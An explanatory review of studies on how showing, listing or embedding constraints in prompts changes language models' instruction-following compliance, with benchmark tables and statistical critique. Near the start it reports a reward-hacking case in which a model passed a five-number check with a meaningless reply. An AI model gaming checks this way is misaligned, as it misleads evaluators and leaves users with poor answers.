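# How showing, listing or embedding constraints in a prompt affects whether language models obey them

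## What does it mean to show, list or embed a constraint, and how is compliance measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written input called a prompt. Most prompts contain a task, such as summarising a report. Many also contain constraints, which are requirements on the output, such as "at most 50 words" or "answer in JSON" (a data format that other software can read). Compliance means that the output meets the constraints. It matters most when another program uses the output, because that program may fail if the format is wrong, even if the content is true.

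A prompt can show a constraint by putting a few finished answers that obey it before the request, list it as a numbered point, or embed it in the sentences of the request. The same rule can be written in all three ways, which raises the question of whether the choice changes how often a model obeys it.

Compliance is separate from correctness, and a model can achieve either without the other, as Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the answer to include exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check. Three other language models graded that reply for quality and gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10, while the same model's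 answer to the question without the constraint scored 9.33.

A model can complete a task without obeying every constraint. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) asked models to write short Python programs under up to six style rules. As rules were added, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable, but the share that both worked and obeyed every rule fell sharply.

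### One request, three placements

Take a request to explain why the sky is blue, with three constraints: at most 50 words, a capital letter at the start of every word, and the keyword "Scattering". In embedded placement the constraints are part of the running sentence:

> Explain why the sky is blue in no more than 50 words, beginning every word with a capital letter and working the keyword "Scattering" into the explanation.

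In list placement they follow the request as separate points:

> Explain why the sky is blue. The answer must follow these rules:
> 1. Use at most 50 words.
> 2. Begin every word with a capital letter.
> 3. Include the keyword "Scattering".

In example placement, worked question-and-answer pairs that obey the constraints come before the request. With a single pair, the prompt might read:

> Here is a question with an answer that obeys its rules. The question is "Explain why the sea is salty in no more than 50 words, beginning every word with a capital letter and including the keyword 'Minerals'." The answer is "Rivers Dissolve Minerals From Rocks And Carry Them To The Sea. The Water Evaporates, But The Minerals Stay Behind." Now explain why the sky is blue in no more than 50 words, beginning every word with a capital letter and including the keyword "Scattering."

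The three prompts have the same task and the same three constraints, so the same answers pass under each. "Sunlight Contains All Colours. Air Causes More Scattering Of Blue Light Than Of Red" passes, and so does "Scattering Of Light By The Ocean Makes The Sky Blue", even though it is false. The prompts differ in where the rules appear, how clearly the layout separates them from the task and from each other, and whether the model has a finished answer to imitate.

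The third prompt still states the rules in words and, unlike the others, states them twice. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the three-way division, builds its example prompts this way, using three pairs. It calls embedded placement "incorporation". The pairs share the type of constraint with the final request, but not always its value. For example, a request for at most 50 words may follow an example that required at least 150.

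Examples can also replace the rule. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng et al., 2025) uses the term "example constraints" for requirements that the prompt never states and the model has to infer from sample outputs. If the sky prompt showed only the finished answer about the sea, a model could plausibly infer the capital letters. It could not infer the word limit, since a 19-word answer fits a limit of 20, 50 or 200, or the keyword "Scattering", since the sample is about salt and rivers. Results for examples added to a stated rule are therefore weak evidence about examples that replace one, and any report of an "example" condition should state which it tested.

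### Four terms that recur

*In-context learning* is when a model adapts its output to examples in the prompt without changing its stored parameters. If the user deletes the pair about the sea, that pair no longer affects the output.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. These prompts can be long. The instructions that Qi and colleagues assembled from 50 real applications, each a system prompt plus a user's query, average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. A rule's location is separate from its form. Purpura and colleagues, for instance, put the task and a list of constraints in the system prompt and only a product description in the user's message, but the same list could go in the user's message.

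*Attention* is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) influences the next one. The model recalculates this influence for every token it produces. In the sky request, the "50" must still have some influence many words later for the answer to end in time.

In *reasoning mode*, a model writes out intermediate thinking before its answer. Ye and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both discard that thinking and check only the final answer. Otherwise, the thinking alone could put a response over a 50-word limit.

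### Checking by code and by a judge model

A short program can check all three constraints in the sky request. It splits the answer at spaces to count the words, checks the first letter of each, and searches for the keyword. This approach goes back to IFEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. A later benchmark paper, *LIFT* (2026), describes IFEval as the first to make instruction following measurable. Zhou and colleagues considered human grading slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and distrusted grading by another model because that model has its own limits. They therefore used only constraints that a program can verify, 25 types in all, including word counts, required keywords and a ban on commas. They wrote 541 prompts with one to three constraints each.

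They first added the constraints to the end of each task, then filtered out illogical combinations, had a model rephrase the prompts, and edited the results by hand. One of their reasons, which is directly relevant to placement, was that with a single fixed wording, nobody could tell whether a model was good at following a constraint or only at following that phrasing of it.

Checks done by code can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks around it cause a plain text comparison to report a failure. So they also compute a "loose" score, which counts a constraint as met if the answer passes in any of eight versions, for instance with the asterisks or the first line removed. The loose score can wrongly pass an answer, because removing the first line can bring one that is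 too long under its word limit.

Many constraints, such as a request for a funny tone, are too hard for a simple program to check. For these, researchers usually ask a second language model, the judge, whether the answer complies. Qi and colleagues also combine a judge with code. The judge finds the relevant passage, such as a paper's abstract, and the code counts its words.

How far to trust a model judge depends on the constraint. On 250 answers, Purpura and colleagues' judge had agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.83 with two human experts, whose agreement with each other was 0.94. That is decent for matters of tone and clarity. Harada and colleagues found a much larger problem on constraints that code can check. With five constraints per prompt, 57.4% of answers met them all according to code, but 81.5% did according to the judge, GPT-4o without worked examples. This overestimate grew with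 the number of constraints. Outside text generation, *OpenComputer* (2026) found that code matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer-use tasks, while a judge model matched them on 95. Code's verdict therefore deserves more weight where code can check the constraint.

*ComplexIF* (2026) reports that the best models now score near the maximum on IFEval, so IFEval no longer separates them. The paper's own tasks set multiple constraints over several turns of conversation and use code to check compliance. The strongest of 14 models met every constraint on fewer than half of these tasks.

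### Two accuracy measures

There are two common ways to turn these checks into a score. Suppose a test has m prompts with n constraints each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to prompt i meets constraint j and 0 if it does not. Then:

- constraint-level accuracy = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ, the share of individual constraints that the answers meet
- prompt-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ, the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint

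Because the second formula multiplies the scores for each constraint, a single 0 makes the whole prompt a failure. If one answer meets all three of its constraints and another meets two of three, constraint-level accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, and prompt-level accuracy is 50%. On IFEval in 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts under strict checking. The names of these measures vary from paper to paper and are sometimes misleading. Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level accuracy" to mean the share of constraints that each answer meets, averaged over answers, which is much closer to constraint-level accuracy as defined here.

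The gap between the measures widens quickly as constraints are added. If a prompt has six constraints and the model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet the first two in 81% of its answers (0.9 × 0.9), the first three in 73%, and all six in about 53% (0.9⁶). It therefore breaks at least one constraint in nearly half of its answers. To meet all six 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 98.3% of the time.

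This result assumes that failures on different constraints are independent. Prompt-level accuracy would stay at 90% if the failures always fell on the same answers, and would drop to 40% if no two fell on the same answer. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the assumption with 15 models and 36 types of constraint checked by code. The correlation between failures on a pair of constraints averaged 0.067, where 0 means that they are unrelated. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that relies on the sentence count.

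When compliance with each constraint is nearly independent, multiplying success rates can predict how often a model obeys all of them, but the rates should come from prompts that also contain the other constraints. Harada and colleagues predicted prompt-level accuracy at ten constraints from each constraint's success rate on its own, and the error averaged 34 percentage points. It fell to 2 points when they used success rates from prompts that also contained the other nine. Constraints are harder to follow when others are present. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length in 99% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in only 20% when there were five others.

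Pooling results across models can also be misleading. In Vasileva's data, models given eight constraints met about 41% of them, and met all eight 5.7% of the time. If each constraint independently had a 41% chance of being met, all eight would be met only about 0.08% of the time. The pooled figure mixes strong models with weak ones, and easy constraints with hard ones. If one model independently met each constraint 80% of the time and another never met any, their pooled rate would be 40%, but their average chance of meeting all eight would be 8.4%, entirely because of the first model.

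The way compliance is measured affects how large a difference between placements appears. If moving the rules from a sentence to a list raised the success rate on each of six independent constraints from 90% to 95%, this improvement would appear as a gain of 5 points in constraint-level accuracy but about 20 points in prompt-level accuracy (from 53% to 74%).

### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison keeps the task, the constraint, the model and the checker fixed and changes only the form of the prompt. The first two sky prompts are such a pair. Without matching, a difference in scores may come from something other than the prompt's form.

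List prompts and embedded prompts can score differently just because they contain different constraints. For example, a model might meet keyword constraints 95% of the time and word limits 60% of the time, regardless of placement. If keywords made up four fifths of the constraints in the list prompts and one fifth in the embedded prompts, with word limits making up the rest, the lists would score 88% and the embedded prompts 67%. The mix of constraints would account for the whole 21-point gap. Harada and colleagues raise a similar objection to using IFEval to study the number of constraints, since its tasks change along with the number. Their own text benchmark attaches between one and ten constraints to each of the same 216 tasks. Scores also depend on the checker. In their five-constraint test, replacing code with a judge shifted the score by 24 points for the same answers.

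Example placement is the hardest of the three to match, because worked pairs make a prompt longer and may repeat the rule as well as illustrate it. Vasileva faced a similar difficulty when testing whether planning instructions help, and compared prompts that contained them with prompts of equal length that did not. A comparable control for worked examples would be question-and-answer pairs of the same length on tasks without a constraint.

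## What happened when the three placements were compared directly?

MulDimIF is the one study that has scored all three placements on the same models. Averaged over 18 models, 63.1% of answers met every constraint when the prompt showed worked examples, 57.2% when it listed the constraints and 52.2% when it embedded them. These averages are newly calculated from the scores Ye and colleagues published for each model, with every model weighted equally. The three sets of prompts also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from placement.

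The study exists in two versions. The first, *A Multi-Dimensional Constraint Framework for Evaluating and Improving Instruction Following* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covered 19 models. The second, by Ye and colleagues, appeared in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. It dropped seven of those models and added three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It lists 18 models but covers only 15, because it counts each Qwen3 model twice, once with reasoning mode and once without. The other 12 models have identical scores in both versions, which suggests that the team did not run them again.

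### From a plain question to a test prompt

Ye and colleagues took user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o turn each request into a test prompt in three steps.

The first step adds constraints from four categories: content (such as a required keyword), format (such as a table or JSON), language (such as capitalization rules) and length. In each round, the pipeline randomly picks a category that the request does not yet have, and GPT-4o adds one or two constraints from it. The paper's example starts with the question "What is the largest animal?" The first round requires every word to start with a capital letter. The next requires the keyword "largest" and a period at the end. Later rounds limit any table to three rows and the whole answer to between 10 and 20 words.

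After each round, GPT-4o checks whether the question states every constraint and whether one answer could satisfy them all. The pipeline would discard, for example, a request for all-lowercase text that must also contain uppercase words.

In the last step, the pipeline picks a placement at random and produces a prompt to match:

- For a list, GPT-4o reduces the request to its core question, adds the words "The output must follow the following rules:" and numbers the constraints below.
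- For embedding, GPT-4o describes the constraints in sentences within the request.
- For examples, the pipeline puts three question-answer pairs with similar constraints before the request.

Six computer science students then spent four weeks reviewing all 9,106 prompts and kept a prompt only when at least two of them found no errors. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted the code that checks the answers, and one student corrected each piece of code before a second had to approve it. The team set aside 7,906 prompts for a training experiment and used the other 1,200 as the test, 400 for each placement.

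The test also has 300 prompts at each of four difficulty levels, which depend on how many categories and constraints a prompt contains. Average accuracy falls steeply from one level to the next:

| Level | Categories | Constraints | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1–2 | 80.82% |
| II | 2 | 2–4 | 62.67% |
| III | 3 | 3–6 | 49.69% |
| IV | 4 | 4–8 | 36.76% |

These scores, like the scores by placement, are prompt-level accuracy, so much of the drop is expected when prompts have more constraints to break. Still, the 44-point drop from Level I to Level IV is about four times the 11-point gap between the best and worst placements. For these models, the number and variety of constraints mattered much more than how the prompt presented them.

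Scoring whole prompts also makes the placement gaps look larger than they are for a single constraint. The test prompts contain about 3.5 constraints on average. If every prompt had exactly that many, all equally hard and independent, the three averages would correspond to success rates per constraint of about 88% with examples, 85% with a list and 83% with embedding. This rough conversion suggests that changing the placement altered the chance of meeting any one constraint by a few percentage points.

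### Scores for each model

| Model | Examples | List | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 40.25 | 36.00 | 32.25 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 68.00 | 54.25 | 48.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.00 | 55.00 | 51.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.00 | 63.00 | 52.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.00 | 59.00 | 49.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 67.75 | 61.25 | 54.00 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 71.50 | 64.00 | 57.75 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 70.50 | 69.50 | 59.50 |
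| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 8B | 42.00 | 28.00 | 28.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 70B | 59.50 | 64.00 | 57.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.50 | 61.00 | 64.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.50 | 61.75 | 65.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.25 | 53.50 | 52.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.50 | 69.00 | 61.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.00 | 41.25 | 38.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.75 | 59.25 | 52.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.50 | 67.00 | 59.00 |
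| GPT-4o | 70.50 | 62.50 | 59.00 |

Examples gave the highest score for 16 of the 18 models. The other two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 70B (a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on the output of a reasoning model), did best with a list. Listing the constraints scored higher than embedding them for 15 models and tied for one. The remaining two, both Gemini 1.5 models, did better with embedding.

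The gaps vary a lot between models. Qwen3 32B without reasoning scores 21 points higher with examples than with embedding, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 70B scores 2 points higher. GPT-4o mini scores almost the same with examples and lists, but at least 8 points lower with embedding. GPT-4 Turbo drops 11.5 points from examples to a list and another 7 from a list to embedding.

### How much of this could be chance?

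Each score in the table comes from 400 prompts. A different 400 would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For the gap between two scores p₁ and p₂, each from its own set of n prompts, the standard error is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

A model might score 57% with lists and 52% with embedding, close to the averages. With 400 prompts for each placement, the standard error of the gap is √(0.2451/400 + 0.2496/400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points. If the two placements were equally good, chance alone would produce gaps of up to 6.9 points (1.96 standard errors) in 95% of such tests. A gap of less than about 7 points for a single model therefore can't be distinguished from chance.

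By that standard, the advantage of examples over embedding is solid, exceeding the noise for 16 of the 18 models. Examples clearly beat lists for ten models and clearly lose to them for one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The advantage of lists over embedding is the weakest of the three results. It exceeds the noise for only seven models, and for the other eight where lists scored higher, the gap could be due to chance.

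Averaging across the 18 models does not get around this, because they all answered the same prompts. If each had answered its own random prompts, the standard error of the average gap would shrink to 3.5/√18, or 0.8 points, and a 5-point advantage for lists would be very unlikely to be chance. As it is, if the 400 embedded prompts happened to include some unusually awkward word limits, every model's embedded score would be lower, and testing more models would not correct that.

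How much averaging helps depends on how far the models fail on the same prompts. Call the average correlation between two models' results ρ, where 0 means that their failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. The standard error of the average gap is then roughly:

SE = 3.5 × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/18]

| ρ | Standard error | Gap needed to exceed the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
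| 0.3 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points |

The 10.9-point average gap between examples and embedding is large enough whatever the correlation (ρ). The 5.9-point gap between examples and lists is large enough unless ρ is above about 0.7, and the 4.9-point gap between lists and embedding is large enough only if ρ is below about 0.5. Ye and colleagues do not report ρ, and calculating it would require the results for each prompt.

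Counting wins has the same problem. Lists won 15 comparisons and lost two, but one unlucky batch of prompts could skew all 17 in the same direction. The probability of getting at least 15 wins by chance would be about 1 in 850 if each comparison were an independent toss of a fair coin, but they are not independent.

The advantage of lists over embedding also depends on which models are tested. It averaged 2.9 points in the first version of the study and 4.9 in the revision. The gap grew because the revision replaced seven models, which averaged 2.1 points, with six Qwen3 runs, which averaged 8.1. The advantage of examples over embedding barely changed, rising from 10.6 points to 10.9. All seven dropped models did best with examples.

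### The models that break the pattern

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model that did clearly worse with examples than with both other placements, scoring 9.25 points lower than with lists and 7.75 lower than with embedding. Ye and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the example prompts contained more language constraints than the others did, since Haiku scored only 49% on these, compared with 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two 8B LLaMA-based models scored even lower on language constraints, at 43% to 45%, and all three did best with examples. Adding examples can therefore hurt compliance in some models, even if it usually helps.

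DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA 70B is a weaker exception. It scored highest with a list, but its three scores are within 6.5 points of each other, too close to establish an order among the placements.

Both Gemini 1.5 models scored 3.5 points higher with embedding than with a list. This difference is also within the noise, so it doesn't show that embedding works better for them. More likely, they gained less from lists than most models did, or nothing at all. All the models answered the same prompts, so a batch of easy embedded prompts or hard list prompts should have favored embedding in the other models too, yet nearly all of those did better with lists.

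### What else differs between the prompts

The 400 list prompts ask different questions, with different constraints, from the 400 embedded prompts, so even a gap too large to be chance might not come from placement. An uneven mix of constraint types between the two sets could affect the gap, since scores averaged over the 18 models were 86% for content constraints but only 68% for length.

Difficulty levels could also be unevenly spread across placements. For example, the list prompts might include 122 at Level I and 78 at Level IV, and the embedded prompts the reverse, with equal numbers at the other two levels. At the average accuracy for each level, that alone would put lists almost 5 points ahead. If the pipeline assigned placements at random, such a large imbalance is unlikely, and differences in difficulty would usually shift the gap by no more than about 2 points. The round totals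 of 400 prompts per placement and 300 per level may even mean that the team put exactly 100 in each combination. But the paper has no table that crosses placement with difficulty or constraint category, so readers cannot check.

The assignment may not have been fully random. The training prompts came from the same pipeline, and they include 3,308 lists and 3,373 embedded prompts but only 1,225 with examples. A random choice among three options would not produce such a lopsided split. Plausibly, there are fewer example prompts because each one needs three other questions with similar constraints, which may not exist for unusual combinations. If so, example prompts would tend to contain constraints that are more common, which may also be easier.

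#### Examples on top of a stated rule

The example prompts also state each rule in running sentences, so the study measures the effect of adding three worked examples to an embedded rule. It cannot show whether examples alone would work, or whether adding them to a numbered list would beat either method.

The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of the examples, either. The paper gives the instructions GPT-4o used to rewrite prompts for lists and for embedding but none for examples, which suggests that the example prompts kept the plainer wording from the earlier steps. If so, they differ from the embedded prompts both in having worked answers and in having rules that are easier to read. Running the same prompts without the three pairs would have separated the two effects.

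The example pairs do not always match the request well, although the paper says they share its subcategories of constraint. One Level IV sample asks for verb conjugations in Traditional Chinese characters and an answer that ends with a period. Its three worked answers share a Markdown heading with the request, but they are all in English, with a capital letter on every word and a required keyword. Poorly matched pairs could make the measured benefit of examples smaller than it would be with good ones.

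#### Padding in the embedded prompts

The embedded prompts contain text that the lists do not. One sample, about how to reverse engineer a video game, requires a JSON object with three levels of nesting and adds that this ensures a detailed and comprehensive process. Another, about the journalist Ida B. Wells, gives a reason for each of its four main requirements. For example, it requires block quotes to "help emphasize her impact".

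This padding comes from the method's instructions to GPT-4o, which call for embedded constraints to be introduced as "descriptive explanations or clarifications" and listed ones to be set out clearly after the core question. The low score for embedding may therefore partly reflect wordiness. A phrase like "detailed and comprehensive" could also encourage a longer answer, which would be a problem in any prompt with a word limit. A person who embeds constraints in a short, direct sentence might lose much less than 5 points compared with a list.

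In three of the four embedded samples, all the constraints also come in separate sentences after the question, where a list would put them. These prompts differ from a list mostly in the numbering and the extra words, and hardly at all in the position of the constraints.

#### Rules that the prompt itself obeys

The prompt in the Ida B. Wells sample asks, among other things, for every word of the answer to start with a capital letter, and every word of the prompt does too. It therefore demonstrates the rule as well as stating it, although the embedding instructions told GPT-4o not to alter the question to satisfy the constraints. One of the list samples has a capitalised question followed by rules in ordinary type. Slips like these make it harder to distinguish showing a constraint from stating it.

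A few samples also raise doubts about the checking. One requires every word to be capitalized but gives a required keyword, "branded fares", in lowercase. If the checking code is case-sensitive, no answer can satisfy both constraints. The code may ignore case, since a worked answer in another sample writes the required keyword "submission" as "Submission". If it doesn't, the placement with more of these impossible prompts would score lower for a reason unrelated to placement.

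### Does the result hold for newer models?

The models in the study date from 2023 to 2025, so they are well behind current ones. Other papers, including *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), have used the 1,200 test prompts, but mainly to test training methods.

Two of these later papers tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Qwen model that was not in the original study. Before further training, the model met every constraint on 56.9% of the prompts in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and on 57.3% in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026). Two separate groups got nearly the same score, which is a good sign that the test as a whole is reliable.

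Yamashita and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy fell with difficulty, from 85.3% at Level I to 32.3% at Level IV, an even steeper drop than the original average. Newer and larger models have the same trouble on other tests. In *ComplexIF*, most of the 14 models pass only about a third as often with three constraints as with one.

However, neither paper breaks down its results by placement, so the gap between examples, lists and embedding on MulDimIF is known only for the older models. Stronger models could have a smaller gap, or a different order among the three placements.

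## Do worked examples secure compliance better than stated rules?

Worked examples usually raise compliance when the prompt also states the rule. They are less reliable on their own, because some models follow a rule better when shown examples than when told the rule, while others do much worse. The kind of constraint also matters, since an example shows a layout or a writing style more clearly than it shows a word limit.

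MulDimIF's example prompts also stated every rule, so we can't tell from their scores what the examples contribute. Measuring that would require comparing prompts with rules alone, examples alone, and both together.

### Constraints that only the examples imply

The most favorable results for examples alone come from AGENTIF, whose 707 prompts are for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search). Qi and colleagues sorted its constraints into three groups. About 70% are plain constraints, which always apply, such as "Answer in Chinese". About 20% are conditional constraints, which apply only in certain situations. The remaining 10% or so are example constraints, which the prompt shows only through examples.

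All 15 models met a larger share of the example constraints than of the plain ones. The table gives five of them, with a newly calculated average for all 15:

| Model | Plain | Conditional | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 35.0% | 84.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 29.2% | 53.8% |
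| Average of 15 models | 54.5% | 35.8% | 73.9% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that concrete examples in a prompt can help a model understand and imitate what the developer wants. That may be true, but their benchmark never presents the same constraint both as an example and as a stated rule, so the constraints shown through examples could simply be easier to follow.

One reason to suspect this is that many of the example constraints may be about format. The paper's appendix illustrates the group with a JSON layout and a passage in Shakespearean English, both obvious at a glance. The paper reports that 38.5% of all constraints concern format, but not how many in this group do.

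GPT-4o met 65.8% of all format constraints. If every example constraint is about format and the conditional ones fall evenly across the remaining types, its success rate on plain format rules would be roughly 67%. Format would then explain around 9 points of the 23-point gap between its success rates on example and plain constraints. If nearly two thirds of the conditional constraints were about format instead, the gap would disappear.

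The way the team collected the constraints may also have favored examples. GPT-4o first extracted the constraints from each prompt, including those implied by examples, and people then checked its list. If GPT-4o missed a subtle implied requirement, it may never have entered the benchmark. The extraction prompt also gives "Follow the narrative style shown" as a model of how to word an implied constraint. A constraint that vague is much easier to satisfy than an exact word count.

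#### Rules that apply only sometimes

Every model had its lowest success rate on conditional constraints, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper", even though the scores exclude cases where the condition did not apply.

To see why models broke these rules, Qi and colleagues took the failures of four models and rewrote each rule so that it always applied, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. More than 30% of the failures became successes. The team concluded that the model had misjudged whether the condition applied in those cases. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the test reran only failures, some of which might have passed after any change of wording.

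Examples are unlikely to solve this problem. To show the keyword rule without stating it, a prompt would need at least one long answer with the word "paper" and one short answer without it. The two answers might also differ in topic or tone, so the model would still have to guess that length determined whether the word appeared.

### The three cases on the same task

When the task stays the same, examples alone look less impressive. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a Python program that checks and summarises data files. Bohr compared four system prompts, with 40 sessions for each:

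- an empty one
- one with rules for minimal code, ending "Write the minimum code that works"
- one with two short Python functions as examples and no rules
- one with both the rules and the examples

In every session, Bohr then asked the model to revise its program for readability, maintainability and error handling. Nearly all the programs worked (317 of 320), but their lengths differed greatly:

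| System prompt | Average length (tokens) | Growth on revision | Growth as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% |
| Rules | 1,113 | 175 | 16% |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 17% |

The rules cut the program's length by more than half, and the examples cut it by only a fifth. Examples helped more when added to the rules, cutting the length by a further 32%, likely because the model could learn from the rules which feature of the examples to copy.

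Bohr argues that rules continue to restrain a program's growth during revision and examples do not, because the examples group added as many tokens as the group with no guidance. The programs written under rules did add fewer tokens, but they grew the most relative to their original length. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that rules keep their effect through revision better than examples do, although the programs written under rules were still by far the shortest afterwards.

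The comparison also favored the rules because they directly stated the quality that Bohr measured, whereas two short example functions can't show how long a whole program should be. Bohr tested only one model on one task, so it is hard to know how far the result extends. Program length is also a matter of degree, unlike a constraint that an answer either meets or breaks.

#### A closer match

In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared all three cases on pass-or-fail constraints. They tested six audio-language models, which take recordings as well as text. The models had to transcribe speech, identify a speaker's emotion or gender, or answer questions about a recording. Each answer also had to follow a format, such as all capitals, JSON or a fixed opening phrase, or show its reasoning step by step.

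In the examples-only case, the team deleted the format rule from the request and the examples, leaving only correctly formatted answers for the model to imitate. The table shows the share of answers in the right format. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice because the team ran it with and without reasoning mode.

| Model | Rule only | One example and rule | One example only | 1–8 examples and rule | 1–8 examples only |
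|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1% | 55.7% | 22.6% | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5% | 98.5% | 33.8% | 98.9% | 71.4% |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8% | 98.0% | 72.6% | 97.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8% | 91.1% | 58.5% | 94.7% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1% | 98.6% | 85.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 98.7% | 99.7% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 91.9% | 99.2% | 73.0% | 99.5% | 80.7% |

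Every model did best with both stated rules and worked examples. A single example raised BLSP-Emo's compliance from 66.8% to 98.0%, and Phi-4-Multimodal improved even more. Gemini with reasoning had almost no room to improve.

Across the seven rows, compliance averaged 76.5% with the rule alone, 75.9% with one to eight examples alone, and 92.2% with both. The results varied widely between models. Phi-4-Multimodal did about 30 points better with examples alone than with the rule alone, while DeSTA2.5-Audio did 24 points worse. In general, models that were already good at following written rules lost the most without them.

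Part of the benefit of combining rules and examples may come from repetition. In the "both" prompts, every example restated the rule in slightly different words, so even a single example meant the model read the rule twice. The results also may not carry over fully to text-only models. Earlier studies found that audio-language models tend to be worse at following written instructions, which would make examples look more useful by comparison.

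Piao and colleagues then removed the task descriptions as well, so that the prompt held only recordings and formatted answers. They left out the questions about recordings, which make no sense without their text. Format compliance rose in five of the seven rows, with Phi-4-Multimodal going from 89.6% to 96.6%. The team argues that the task descriptions, which varied in wording from example to example, had distracted the models. But without the descriptions, the models generally did worse at the tasks themselves unless the examples included written reasoning, which suggests that a model can copy the form of an answer without working out its purpose.

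### What a model can learn from an example

Researchers had seen this separation between form and content before. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues reported that randomizing the answers in worked examples, such as by labelling a glowing film review "negative", often did little harm to a model's accuracy. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), by Dwivedi and Soni, summarises the lesson that examples help mainly by showing the format and the kind of input to expect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that correct answers still helped more than random ones.

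Piao and colleagues ran a similar test on two of their models by pairing each recording with the answer to a different one. Format compliance did not change. Transcription got worse, because a model can't work out what a speaker said from transcripts of other recordings. Emotion recognition held up, since the shuffled answers still showed the four available labels.

If examples mainly convey format, one or two should be enough. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested a system that turns help-desk requests into formal access policies and found that the first example improved accuracy significantly, but more examples did not improve it further.

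#### Which features are required?

An example has many features, and nothing in it marks which ones are compulsory. In Bohr's results, Gemini split its programs into an average of 4.4 functions when guided only by the two short example functions, compared with 3.2 without guidance and 2.0 under the rules. It also wrote a description for almost every function, just as it did without guidance. It seems to have learned to write more functions from the examples, which were meant to make it write less code.

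Models can also pick up unintended features of examples. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, phi-3.5-mini, had to label online comments true or false. Without a system prompt or examples, nearly all its answers broke the required format. Two or four examples reduced the failures, but a system prompt with no examples reduced them further, almost to zero. The examples, half of which were labelled "true", also shifted the model's labels towards an even split, although "true" was correct for only 10.8% of the comments.

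Larger models may be less prone to this kind of copying. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes prompts where every example happened to have the same answer but the final question had a different one. OLMo3-7B usually repeated the examples' answer, and on a letter-counting task it was right almost 0% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version did the actual task more often, though not consistently.

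#### How many examples does it take?

In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) measured how much a few examples leave unclear about a rule. They changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by adding 5 to every result, so that 123 + 10 equals 138. Models answered the same questions either from a written rule with no examples or from as many as 512 examples with no rule. The scores measure correctness, but on most questions a model had to follow the new rule to be correct.

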